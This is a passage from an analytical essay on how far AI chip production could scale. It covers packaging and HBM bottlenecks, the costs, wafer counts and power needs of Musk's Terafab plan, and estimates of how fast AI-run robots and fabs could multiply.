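Better yield won't add much, because TSMC already gets 98–99% for packages 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once.

### Getting around CoWoS

Intel sells the main alternative, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate only where dies need to connect, instead of placing all the dies on one large interposer. This uses much less silicon and avoids scrapping a big interposer when something goes wrong. DIGITIMES reports that Amazon plans to use EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and that Google plans to use it for its ninth-generation TPU a year later. EMIB still needs substrates, and more complicated ones, so it could make that shortage worse.

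Packaging companies other than TSMC are also expanding. By the end of 2027, DIGITIMES expects Taiwan's ASE to have 45,000 wafers a month of CoWoS-like capacity and the American company Amkor to have 20,000. Their combined capacity would be about what TSMC had at the end of 2025. Much of ASE's and Amkor's capacity will go to server processors such as AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, which leaves more of TSMC's lines free for accelerators.

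Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer with a large rectangular panel. A common size, 510 by 515 mm, has almost four times the area of a wafer and wastes less space at the edges. AMD plans to start using a version from the Taiwanese company Powertech for some Venice processors in the second half of 2027. That wouldn't prove that the method works for a large accelerator with many HBM stacks, but the larger area makes it a promising route to much higher volumes.

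### Getting by with less HBM

HBM is harder to replace. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI agents working alone for hours might not need fast memory, so accelerators could use ordinary DRAM, which yields three or four times as many bits per wafer. Dylan Patel replied that such chips would waste most of their arithmetic capacity waiting for data. He also doubts that customers want slower models. He thinks Anthropic could charge a quarter or a fifth as much for its Opus 4.6 model if it ran at half speed, and he takes the lack of such a product as a sign that few people would use it.

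His second argument depends on current prices. If HBM stays scarce and computing becomes much more expensive, slower, cheaper memory could become attractive for work that can run overnight. Designers can also combine the two, using HBM for the data a chip needs constantly and ordinary DRAM for the rest. That would stretch the supply of HBM, perhaps by a factor of two. AI chips would still depend on DRAM production, because the slower memory comes from the same fabs as HBM.

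### Ten times and a thousand times

HBM is harder to multiply than packaging at either scale. The 1.7-fold growth expected in 2027 combines a 1.36-fold increase in HBM's share of wafers with 1.27-fold growth from extra wafers and denser chips. The share can't rise forever. If it stops at 60%, 2.7 times its level at the end of 2026, extra wafers and denser chips would have to supply the remaining 3.7-fold increase needed to reach ten times today's HBM output. At that 1.27-fold annual rate, this would take about five and a half years.

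| Growth assumed | Ten times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS doubles every year, as in 2023–26 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| CoWoS grows 1.4 times a year, as reported for 2026–28 | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| HBM takes up to 60% of DRAM wafers, other growth 1.27 times a year | 5.5 years | 25 years |

On these numbers, HBM would reach ten times its current output sooner than CoWoS would at its slower growth rate. But that rate reflects customer demand so far, and TSMC has already shown it can expand CoWoS much faster. Memory makers are adding few wafers despite record spending. New fabs could change that after 2028. If they raised wafer growth from about 7% a year to 20%, a tenfold increase in HBM would take under four years.

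The HBM row is probably too optimistic for a thousandfold increase. It assumes memory makers keep packing about 19% more bits onto each wafer every year for 25 years, which compounds to a factor of more than 70. Without those gains, they would need over 350 times as many DRAM wafers, and many more EUV machines to print them. Packaging would need an enormous number of substrates and testers, but its tools are simpler and several companies already offer alternatives to CoWoS.

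3D DRAM is memory's best chance of catching up. It would build memory cells in layers on a single die, as flash makers already do. Patel thinks it will very likely arrive by the end of the decade or early in the next. It would produce far more bits per EUV pass, but memory makers would first have to replace many of the tools in their fabs.

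## What would it cost in money and electricity?

Many suppliers expand slowly because they are afraid of building too much. Someone with enough money could take on that risk for them or build the factories directly. Elon Musk is trying to build one himself with Terafab, a chip factory in Texas for Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI. Its target is so large that several analysts have tried to estimate the cost.

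### The Terafab plan

Musk announced Terafab on 21 March 2026. He wants to make a terawatt (1,000 GW) of AI chips a year, but gave no date for reaching that. He put world output at about 20 GW a year, or 2% of what his companies will eventually need, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. The goal is about 50 times that output. His 20 GW probably includes servers and cooling, because it is close to the 17 GW estimated earlier for the year to September 2025, which includes them.

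A single factory site would make masks, logic and memory, and package and test the chips. It would start at 100,000 wafers a month and grow to a million. Musk wants to put about 80% of the output on solar-powered satellites because US electricity supply is only 0.5 TW, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk is bringing in Tesla, SpaceX, xAI together* (2026).

The budgets published so far are much smaller than the goal:

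| Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $20 billion | Reported price at launch |
| May 2026 | $55 billion, possibly rising to $119 billion | SpaceX's application to Grimes County, Texas |
| August 2026 | $16.8 billion | First phase, with 3,000 jobs |

The May figures come from Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026), and the August figures come from Kite's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* (2026). The county has also waived all property tax on the site in exchange for $10 million up front and $20 million a year for 35 years.

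Intel joined Terafab in April and will provide its 14A manufacturing process. TSMC might also take part. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed in October that the two sides were talking, but said TSMC would have to run any fab it used, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. Musk insists on running the factory himself and has offered only to lease TSMC part of it.

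On 20 October Musk said he hoped to make a first test chip at a research fab in Austin around the second quarter of 2027 and to start volume production at the main site in the second half of 2028. He called the dates aspirational, with "big error bars" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*, 2026).

It isn't clear how far construction has got. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites Dodge Construction Network data that rank the first phase as the largest non-residential project to start in the United States in October. But in early December, Graves's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026) reported that the construction window had only just opened and officials were still reviewing permits.

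Even if work started that week, there would be 19 to 25 months before production in the second half of 2028. McKinsey's figure for some American fabs is over 50 months, and Intel itself doesn't plan to introduce 14A until 2028. Large volumes seem more likely in the 2030s.

### How many fabs make a terawatt?

The research firm Bernstein estimated what the full target would take each year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*:

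- 22.4 million wafers of GPU dies
- 2.7 million wafers of ordinary processors
- 15.8 million wafers of HBM

Bernstein started from the power of a rack and worked back to dies and wafers. The GPU number is fairly easy to reproduce from Nvidia's plans for its Rubin Ultra rack, which would hold 576 large dies and draw 600 kW:

- 1 TW ÷ 600 kW ≈ 1.67 million racks
- 1.67 million racks × 576 dies ≈ 960 million dies
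- 960 million dies ÷ 22.4 million wafers ≈ 43 working dies per wafer

A wafer has room for about 60 dies of this size, so Bernstein seems to have assumed a yield of around 70%, which is reasonable.

Its estimate of 142 to 358 fabs is harder to follow. Bernstein assumed that each fab processes 50,000 wafers a month and costs $35 billion. The wafers listed above would fill only 68 fabs of that size, and published accounts of the estimate don't explain why Bernstein's figure is at least twice as high.

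At $35 billion per fab, the total is about $5 trillion at the low end and $12.5 trillion at the high end. This fits the range of $5–13 trillion quoted in *Terafab* by fernandovd, a former ASML engineer. The widely reported figure of $5 trillion is therefore probably the bottom of Bernstein's range. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims* pairs that figure with the top estimate of 358 fabs, which would put each fab at an implausibly low $14 billion. Bernstein called the calculation "very rough".

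Patel's wafer counts, used earlier to estimate the need for lithography machines, are much higher:

| Wafers per gigawatt | Bernstein | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| GPU logic | 22,400 | 55,000 (all 3 nm chips) |
| Other logic | 2,700 (ordinary processors) | 6,000 (5 nm chips) |
| Memory | 15,800 (HBM only) | 170,000 (all DRAM) |

Bernstein's total is about 25,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, and Patel's is about 61,000. Patel includes network chips and switches, and he may assume lower yields. But his gigawatt also covers cooling, while Bernstein's covers only the racks, so Patel's should power fewer chips. Most of the gap is unexplained.

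The memory gap is easier to explain. At 3 kW per Rubin, a gigawatt powers about 330,000 Rubins. Each has 96 memory dies, which makes 32 million dies in total. An HBM die is at least 11 mm along one edge. If it is roughly square, about 500 fit on a wafer, so 32 million dies need 63,000 wafers at perfect yield and 90,000 at 70%. Each of Bernstein's 15,800 wafers would have to supply 2,000 good dies, so its HBM figure, as reported, looks at least four times too low.

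The other 80,000 of Patel's 170,000 wafers would be ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds about three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, so these would provide roughly 700 GB per Rubin. That is plausible, because every pair of Rubins shares a server processor that has its own large memory.

These differences matter for the cost. Tom's Hardware thinks that a typical leading-edge logic fab processes 20,000 wafers a month and costs about $30 billion, while a DRAM fab processes 150,000 and costs at least $20 billion. Applying those numbers to both sets of wafer counts gives:

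| For 1 TW of chips a year | Bernstein's wafers | Patel's wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic fabs | 105 | 254 |
| Cost of logic fabs | $3.1 trillion | $7.6 trillion |
| Memory fabs | 9 | 94 |
| Cost of memory fabs | $0.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Total | $3.3 trillion | $9.5 trillion |

Packaging plants would add hundreds of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware estimates the cost at "well north of $4 trillion", partly because it adds fabs to allow for imperfect yield, though Bernstein's wafer counts already seem to include that allowance.

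Fabs cost roughly $3 billion to $10 billion for each gigawatt of annual output. At that price, Terafab's $16.8 billion first phase could make 2 to 5 GW of chips a year, and the full $119 billion could make 12 to 36 GW. If the factory worked as well as TSMC's, the plan SpaceX has filed could roughly match Musk's estimate of current world output. That would be a huge achievement for a newcomer, but it is a few percent of a terawatt.

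Musk's own target of a million wafers a month also falls short. Split between logic and memory in the right proportions, those wafers would yield about 290 GW of chips a year by Bernstein's figures and about 50 GW by Patel's.

### Is the industry too slow?

Musk argues that Terafab is needed because existing suppliers won't build enough. He said of Samsung, TSMC and Micron that "there's a maximum rate at which they're comfortable expanding" (van Gerven, 2026, *Musk takes chip manufacturing in-house*). When TSMC's CEO, Wei, said that there were no shortcuts to building a fab, Musk replied that Terafab wouldn't exist if TSMC could keep up with his demand (Wccftech, *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist*).

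He has a point, because TSMC and the memory makers do expand cautiously. A company that uses all the chips it makes doesn't have to guess what customers will order, though it still loses money if its robots and satellites don't sell.

Musk also expects to learn faster. A designer in California now sends a chip to Taiwan and may wait weeks for measurements. If one site made the masks, printed the wafers and tested the packages, engineers could see the result of a change much sooner.

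fernandovd worked for years on the image sensors inside EUV machines, and he takes this argument seriously. He thinks a single site could cut the time between a design and its test results from months to weeks. But he argues that Musk's methods worked in cars and rockets because the established companies there had become complacent. Chipmakers and their suppliers have spent decades pushing against physical limits. He points to China, which has spent twenty years and enormous sums on its chip industry and is, in his view, still five to ten years behind in logic.

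He is also sceptical of Musk's claim that the industry gets clean rooms wrong. Musk wants to keep wafers in sealed pods so that the room doesn't have to be clean. Fabs already move wafers in such pods, but the wafers reportedly spend about 70% of their processing time outside them.

fernandovd's main objection is about volume. He calculates that a terawatt of chips a year would need about 430 EUV machines, more than the 330 or so that chipmakers had at the end of 2025. Patel's ratio gives 3,500. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight for two reasons of about equal size. fernandovd assumes that each machine makes 1.64 million passes a year, compared with Patel's 590,000, and that a terawatt takes 700 million passes instead of 2 billion. His machine speed is close to ASML's official rating, which the whole fleet probably doesn't reach, and he seems to allow too little for memory. But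 even his low estimate would take ASML's entire production for several years.

Other inputs look no easier to obtain. He estimates that Terafab would need about 40 times TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity and 12 to 15 times the world's output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). He suggests building up to 50–100 GW a year over a decade as a realistic but very ambitious alternative.

Musk says that ASML and other suppliers are speeding up deliveries to Terafab. This might help him get started, but unless ASML also makes more machines, early deliveries to Texas will delay deliveries to other customers. Investing in the suppliers could raise world output faster, for instance by paying for Zeiss to train more people and build more mirror workshops.

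### Fabs are the cheap part

Fabs keep working for many years, so $5 trillion spread over a decade would be $500 billion a year. No single company could raise that much, but it is about half of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this spending will approach $1 trillion annualised in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

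Buying the chips and installing them costs far more. Patel puts a gigawatt of AI data centre at about $50 billion. fernandovd cites a breakdown from Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data centre company Crusoe:

- $30 billion for the GPUs
- $19 billion for the building and power plant
- $10 billion for other AI equipment

That makes $59 billion per gigawatt, or $59 trillion per terawatt. To use a new terawatt of chips every year, the world would have to spend about half its annual economic output on AI data centres.

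A company with its own fabs could avoid some of this cost. The $30 billion for GPUs includes large profits for Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers. The fabs cost only $3–10 billion per gigawatt of annual output, and they can make another gigawatt the next year. This is probably the best economic argument for Terafab. But even if the GPUs were free, the other items would cost $29 trillion per terawatt.

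### The cost of a thousandfold increase

At $50 billion per gigawatt, Musk's 20 GW a year comes to $1 trillion a year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of current spending. A thousand times as much would cost $1,000 trillion a year, nine or ten times the world's annual output, so nobody could pay for it at anything like today's prices.

A thousandfold increase in computing power is much cheaper, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI has given two rates for how fast computing power per dollar rises: about 30% a year historically, and 49% a year since 2023. If today's annual spending is $1 trillion and the improvement rate is *r*, then buying 1,000 times as much computing power after *t* years costs:

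annual spending ≈ $1,000 trillion ÷ (1 + r)^t

| Years to reach 1,000 times | At 30% a year | At 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | $140 trillion | $50 trillion |
| 10 | $73 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 15 | $20 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 20 | $5 trillion | $0.3 trillion |

These figures are in today's dollars. They assume that the cost of buildings and power falls as fast as the cost of chips, which is only roughly right, and that chips can keep improving for that long.

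The first row matches the recent growth of 2.5 times a year in computing power sold. Continuing that trend until chip output has grown a thousandfold would cost at least $50 trillion a year by the end, so funding would probably run out well before then. Over 15 years, the same increase would cost between 2% and 20% of today's world economic output. The lower end is quite affordable, but the upper end would be possible only if AI had already made the world much richer.

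### Twenty terawatts of electricity

A thousandfold increase would raise the power needed by each year's new chips from 20 GW to 20 TW. That is almost six times the world's average electricity generation of about 3.5 TW. It is also more than all the energy people use, including oil for cars and gas for heating. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts world energy consumption in 2021 at 5 × 10²⁰ joules, an average of about 16 TW.

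Companies also keep using chips after the year they buy them. If chips last five years, producing 20 TW of them a year means 100 TW running at once. If a square metre of solar panel delivers 40 watts on average over day and night, powering those chips would take about 2.5 million km² of panels, more than a quarter of the area of the Sahara.

Electricity is a serious problem for Terafab too. Musk expects 100 to 200 GW of its chips to stay on Earth each year. At 200 GW a year, five years of these chips would draw 1 TW, twice the average US electricity supply.

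He wants to put the rest in orbit, where he says sunlight is five times as intense as on the surface. He thinks running models there could be cheaper within three years. If solar panels turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, 800 GW of new satellites a year would need about 2,400 km² of panels, nearly the area of Luxembourg. Rockets would have to carry up those panels, the chips and the radiators that cool them. The satellites wouldn't depend on the power grid, but they would still need chips from a fab.

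### How efficient can chips become?

More efficient chips can do more computing with the same electricity. They don't make Musk's target any easier to reach, because it is measured in terawatts of power. But most people who want more chips want them for computing, so it matters how far efficiency can improve.

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for conventional chips, which use a transistor technology called CMOS. Their model has two sources of energy use:

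energy per operation = energy to switch the transistors + energy to charge the wires

The first part is the energy of one switch times the number of switches. The second depends on the number of wires, their length, their capacity to hold charge, and the square of the voltage. Nobody knows exactly how small a future transistor or wire could be, so the researchers set a range for each quantity and drew thousands of random combinations.

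For 16-bit arithmetic, the model's median estimate of the efficiency limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. The overall range is 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

Chips have used up little of this so far. The AI chips sold in the year to September 2025 drew about 590 watts per H100e, compared with 700 watts for an H100. fernandovd's comparison shows a larger gain, with operations per watt rising about 15-fold from the H100 to Rubin, but he attributes about half of that to shorter number formats. In the model, energy use rises with the square of a number's length, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts energy use by a factor of 16, but designers can't keep repeating that reduction.

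The electricity needed for 1,000 times today's annual output of computing power depends heavily on where in the range the limit falls. The last column assumes that the 40% annual gains mentioned earlier continue from the H100's launch in 2022.

| Limit relative to the H100 | New demand each year, with servers and cooling | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 400 GW | 2034 |
| 200 times | 100 GW | 2038 |
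| 1,000 times | 20 GW | 2043 |

Even 100 GW a year would be hard to provide, because after five years it would add up to the whole US electricity supply. But it is far more realistic than 20 TW.

Other kinds of chip might eventually be more efficient. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures per 8-bit operation, which puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times better than current chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory go further. Nobody has a practical design for a large AI chip that gets near either limit.

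### The physical ceiling

Forethought also estimated how far chip production could grow before the Earth runs out of energy to run the chips, if efficiency stayed the same. The calculation is short:

1. Data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and AI used 10–20% of that, so AI's share was 0.1–0.3%.
2. AI's share could rise about 100-fold, to 10–30%.
3. Solar power on Earth could raise the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold.

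Multiplying 100 by 3,000 gives 300,000, which Forethought describes as about five orders of magnitude. Collecting the Sun's entire output with panels in space would raise the limit roughly another billionfold.

Some of the possible growth in the first factor, AI's share of world electricity, has already happened. Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for all the AI chips sold through 2025, which is about 0.9% of world electricity. That share could rise only 12- to 35-fold before reaching 10–30%, so the ceiling is now about 35,000 to 100,000 times the chips installed at the end of 2025.

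The 3,000-fold increase in energy would turn 16 TW into 48,000 TW, more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, including what falls on oceans and clouds. Forethought deliberately leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and calls its work a rough research note.

A thousandfold increase is well within physical limits. At this ceiling, AI could use roughly 1,000 to 3,000 TW, and the 100 TW of chips calculated above would be about 3–10% of that. Factories, money and the time it takes to build power plants will limit growth long before the supply of sunlight does.

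### Could AI revenue pay for it?

AI revenue is growing fast enough to support a lot more building in the next few years. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's buildout that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies.

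The companies that build most of the data centres are nearing the limit of what they can pay for from their own income, though. In June Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (*AI data centers*). After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

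The Information goes further and calls capital, not computing power, the main bottleneck. It said this when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Both views could be right, since a lender may be willing to finance Anthropic's next data centre but hesitate to finance a smaller firm's.

As companies rely more on outside money, investors' moods matter more. A fall in AI share prices makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and may also make lenders more cautious. If investors lost confidence for even a year or two, chipmakers would probably delay new fabs, and output would be lower several years later.

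A tenfold increase in computing power over five years would require annual spending to rise to between $1.4 trillion and $2.7 trillion, depending on how fast chips improve. AI companies and their customers could plausibly afford that if revenue keeps growing at even a fraction of its recent pace.

Going much further would be harder to fund. Large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If all AI spending grew that fast from $1 trillion, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years and all of it in about nine. Epoch AI expects that once the leading AI companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require spending to more than double annually. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

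At the slower rate of improvement in the table above, the chips and data centres for a thousandfold increase over 15 years would cost $20 trillion a year. Workers receive roughly half of world output, or a little over $50 trillion a year, so AI would have to earn revenue equal to more than a third of all wages today just to pay for them. It could earn that much if it did a large part of the world's work or created a lot of new output, but investors would have to put up much of the money before they knew whether it would.

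## Could AI and robots build chip factories much faster?

The timetables so far assume that people design the machines, build the fabs and work out how to raise yields. Advanced AI could take over the engineering and later control robots that do the physical work. The extra chips would run more AI, which could then build more fabs.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. Each has a built-in delay.

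- **Software:** AI develops better training methods and other software. The delay is about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model.
- **Chip technology:** AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The delay is many months, because fabs have to adopt the new technology and then make a stock of chips.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots do all the work of building and running chip factories, starting with mining the raw materials. The delay is years, because new fabs take years to build.

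Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, then chip research, and then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip research needs physical experiments, and much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to the next at companies that don't build AI models. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed fairly slowly.

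A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. Forethought estimates the chance of this at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, taking each loop alone and assuming full automation.

The slowest loop gets the highest number because twice as many robots, with twice as many factories and mines, can build twice as many robots and factories. Production would therefore keep doubling at a steady pace even if nobody invented anything, and any improvement in the robots would speed up the doubling. Scarcer raw materials would slow it down, but in the past innovation has more than made up for that.

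The 80% estimate leaves out regulation and conflict, so it isn't a forecast that the loop will happen. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that regulation could only delay the loop, because the profits would be enormous and some country would allow the robots. This argument is less convincing for chips than for industry in general, because a country that allows the robots still can't make leading-edge chips without ASML's machines.

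### From better-run factories to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, divide the growth of physical production into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them in real time, reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

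2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) ≈ 10

The first two factors come from studies of how far the best workers and firms outperform the average. The third assumes that many office workers move into manual jobs. A summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says the tenfold increase could happen within a few years.

Chip production would probably gain much less than this. Leading-edge fabs are already almost fully automated, so their output depends more on machines than on workers. TSMC is also one of the best-run manufacturers in the world, so it has less room to improve by catching up with the best. AI direction could help more with construction. The slowest American projects take 50 months, and they would finish 40% sooner if they matched the 30 or so months that are normal in East Asia. AI direction might also help Zeiss train people to make mirrors.

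In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, until the network as a whole could reproduce itself, without any single robot needing to copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things to precise designs. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

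Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such biological comparisons weak evidence. They show that some physical things can double very fast, but not that chip factories can. Flies grow from food that is already around them, and their brains can't run arbitrary software. Hardly anyone has studied how long even a very large number of capable AIs would take to develop specific future technologies.

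### Where the one-year estimate comes from

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could double in about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, even with today's physical technology. They reach this estimate in two ways.

One estimate compares what factories produce in a year with what their buildings and equipment cost. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make the doubling two to four times faster, so that it takes a year or less.

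The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because new factories cost much more than renting space in old ones, then shorten it again because AI would reduce the labour cost of making robots. They give this method less weight, and they end their appendix with a more cautious estimate of "a few years" for initial doubling times.

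A short payback time means that people will want to build more, but it is a poor guide to how quickly they can. For example, the fabs for a gigawatt of AI chips a year cost roughly $3 billion to $10 billion, and the finished chips sell for about $30 billion. Ignoring materials and other running costs, the fabs would pay for themselves in one to four months. But fab capacity doesn't double every few months, because suppliers can't make the machines that fast.

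Binder's method avoids this problem by following physical inputs. The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how much steel goes into machinery. In an economy that reinvests everything, output has three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, leaving 40 cents for expansion. If producing a dollar of output a year takes 70 cents of equipment, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.40 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.57 a year and double in ln(2) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.2 years.

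These round numbers are only an illustration, but Binder gets a similar answer from almost 400 industries in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His calculation assumes full automation and no other new technology:

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories keep today's hours | 1.2 years |
| Same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | 2.1 years |
| Longer hours, dearer mining and energy, and construction delays | 9 months to 1.2 years |
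| Same, with some output going to consumers | 1.2 to 2.2 years |

In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if the economy also changes its production methods to suit robots. He plays down the cost of robots in his article, but in the table a tenfold increase in that cost makes the doubling time nearly twice as long.

These are averages for a whole economy, and some of the speed comes from running factories for more hours a week. Leading-edge fabs can't gain much that way, because they already run day and night.

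### Ten doublings

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). That is ten years at one doubling a year, or 20 months at one every two months.

Doublings would probably get faster as people and AIs learned to make robots more cheaply. From the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubles after every three, and the first doubling takes a year, then ten doublings take:

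3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ + ⅛ ≈ 5.4 years

| Growth rate doubles after | Years to 1,000 times, if the first doubling takes 1 year | If it takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 30 |
| 5 doublings | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 doublings | 5.4 | 16 |
| 1 doubling | 2 | 6 |

The early doublings take up most of the time. In the 5.4-year example, the first three take more than half of it and produce only an eightfold increase. How soon the first few doublings can happen therefore matters more than the speed robots might eventually reach.

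At the growth rate of 1.2 times a year estimated from TSMC's plans, leading-edge wafer capacity would double only every 3.8 years. To double it every year, the industry would have to expand about four times as fast. AI computing power has recently doubled even faster, about every nine months, but much of that growth came from better chips and from wafers reallocated to AI.

### What the first doublings wait for

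According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an automated economy would start with the wrong factories for maximum growth, because the United States makes too many consumer goods and services and not enough machinery and raw metal. Machinery is about 1% of US output now and would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Machine tools are in short supply, and robot makers would need them to produce more machine tools.

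Binder therefore expects economic output to take several years to double after AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then double again in two more. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, are more cautious about robots. In their scenario, demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027, and ordinary people still run the factories. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest parts would be the precision gears in the joints. Gear makers work only to micrometre tolerances and don't need clean rooms, so they could expand much more easily than chipmakers.

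Construction delays slow growth too, but less than one might expect. If equipment sits unfinished for *τ* years before it produces anything, a growing economy has to order it when the economy is smaller. A simplified version of Binder's equation is:

g × e^(gτ) ≈ 0.79

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate, and 0.79 is the rate Binder finds with no delays and factories running around the clock. A fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so suppose the average delay between spending money on it and getting output is two to three years. The doubling time would then be 1.9 to 2.2 years, and a thousandfold increase would take about 19 to 22 years.

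The chip industry could grow faster than this average for a while, because it is a small part of the economy and could take steel, robots and electricity from other industries. But it can't get EUV mirrors that way, so the first few doublings depend largely on specialised suppliers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed a dozen arguments about whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Three support it:

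- Workers would no longer be scarce, because companies could build more of them.
- A larger workforce of AIs would also do more research, which would make every worker more productive.
- Even a one-off gain from automation would mean very fast growth if it happened within a few years.

One argument against explosive growth is that factories and machines can't multiply fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent it, because the stock of physical capital would need to grow by only about 30% a year. As a precedent, they cite China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%.

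They also consider what happens if AI can't do a tenth of all tasks. Output still rises about 32-fold under pessimistic assumptions about how much those tasks hold up the rest, because people can move into them. Binder makes a similar point. Moving people helps with tasks that more workers can do faster, but extra workers don't shorten the time it takes to finish a wafer.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most human work arrives. They warn against high confidence because the economic models have never been tested in such conditions. Even with explosive growth of 30% a year, chip output growing at the same rate would double every 2.6 years and take 26 years to increase a thousandfold.

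### What better thinking can't shorten

Some steps take a certain time however clever the engineers are. These figures are rough:

| Step | Time | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| A wafer's trip through the fab | About 3 months | Choose better experiments, so that fewer rounds are needed |
| Assembling an EUV machine | 4–5 months, or 7–9 with installation | Design machines that are easier to assemble |
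| Testing equipment for faults that appear with use | Weeks to months | Test more units at once |
| Concrete reaching full strength | About a month | Schedule other work around it |

Simulation can't yet replace test wafers. A small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and the fab's sensors may not pick up the cause. Some defects appear only when the line runs at high volume. Even a perfect analyst would need real wafers to find these problems.

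But AI could make each round of test wafers more useful. A ramp of one to two years allows four to eight rounds of three months each. If AI needed only two rounds, the ramp would take six months. This is speculative, though it seems more likely than a simulation so accurate that fabs need no test wafers.

None of these delays limits how many fabs companies can build at the same time. ASML, for example, could assemble a thousand machines at once if it had enough space, parts and trained people. These fixed delays set the minimum time to build one generation of fabs, while the number of fabs in each generation depends on the suppliers.

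The suppliers' know-how is a harder problem. Many people who polish mirrors or tune etching tools learned by working beside more experienced colleagues and have never written down everything they know. An AI company can't train a model on knowledge nobody has recorded. Suppliers could record it with cameras and sensors, but they would need a reason to share it, because it is much of what makes them hard to replace.

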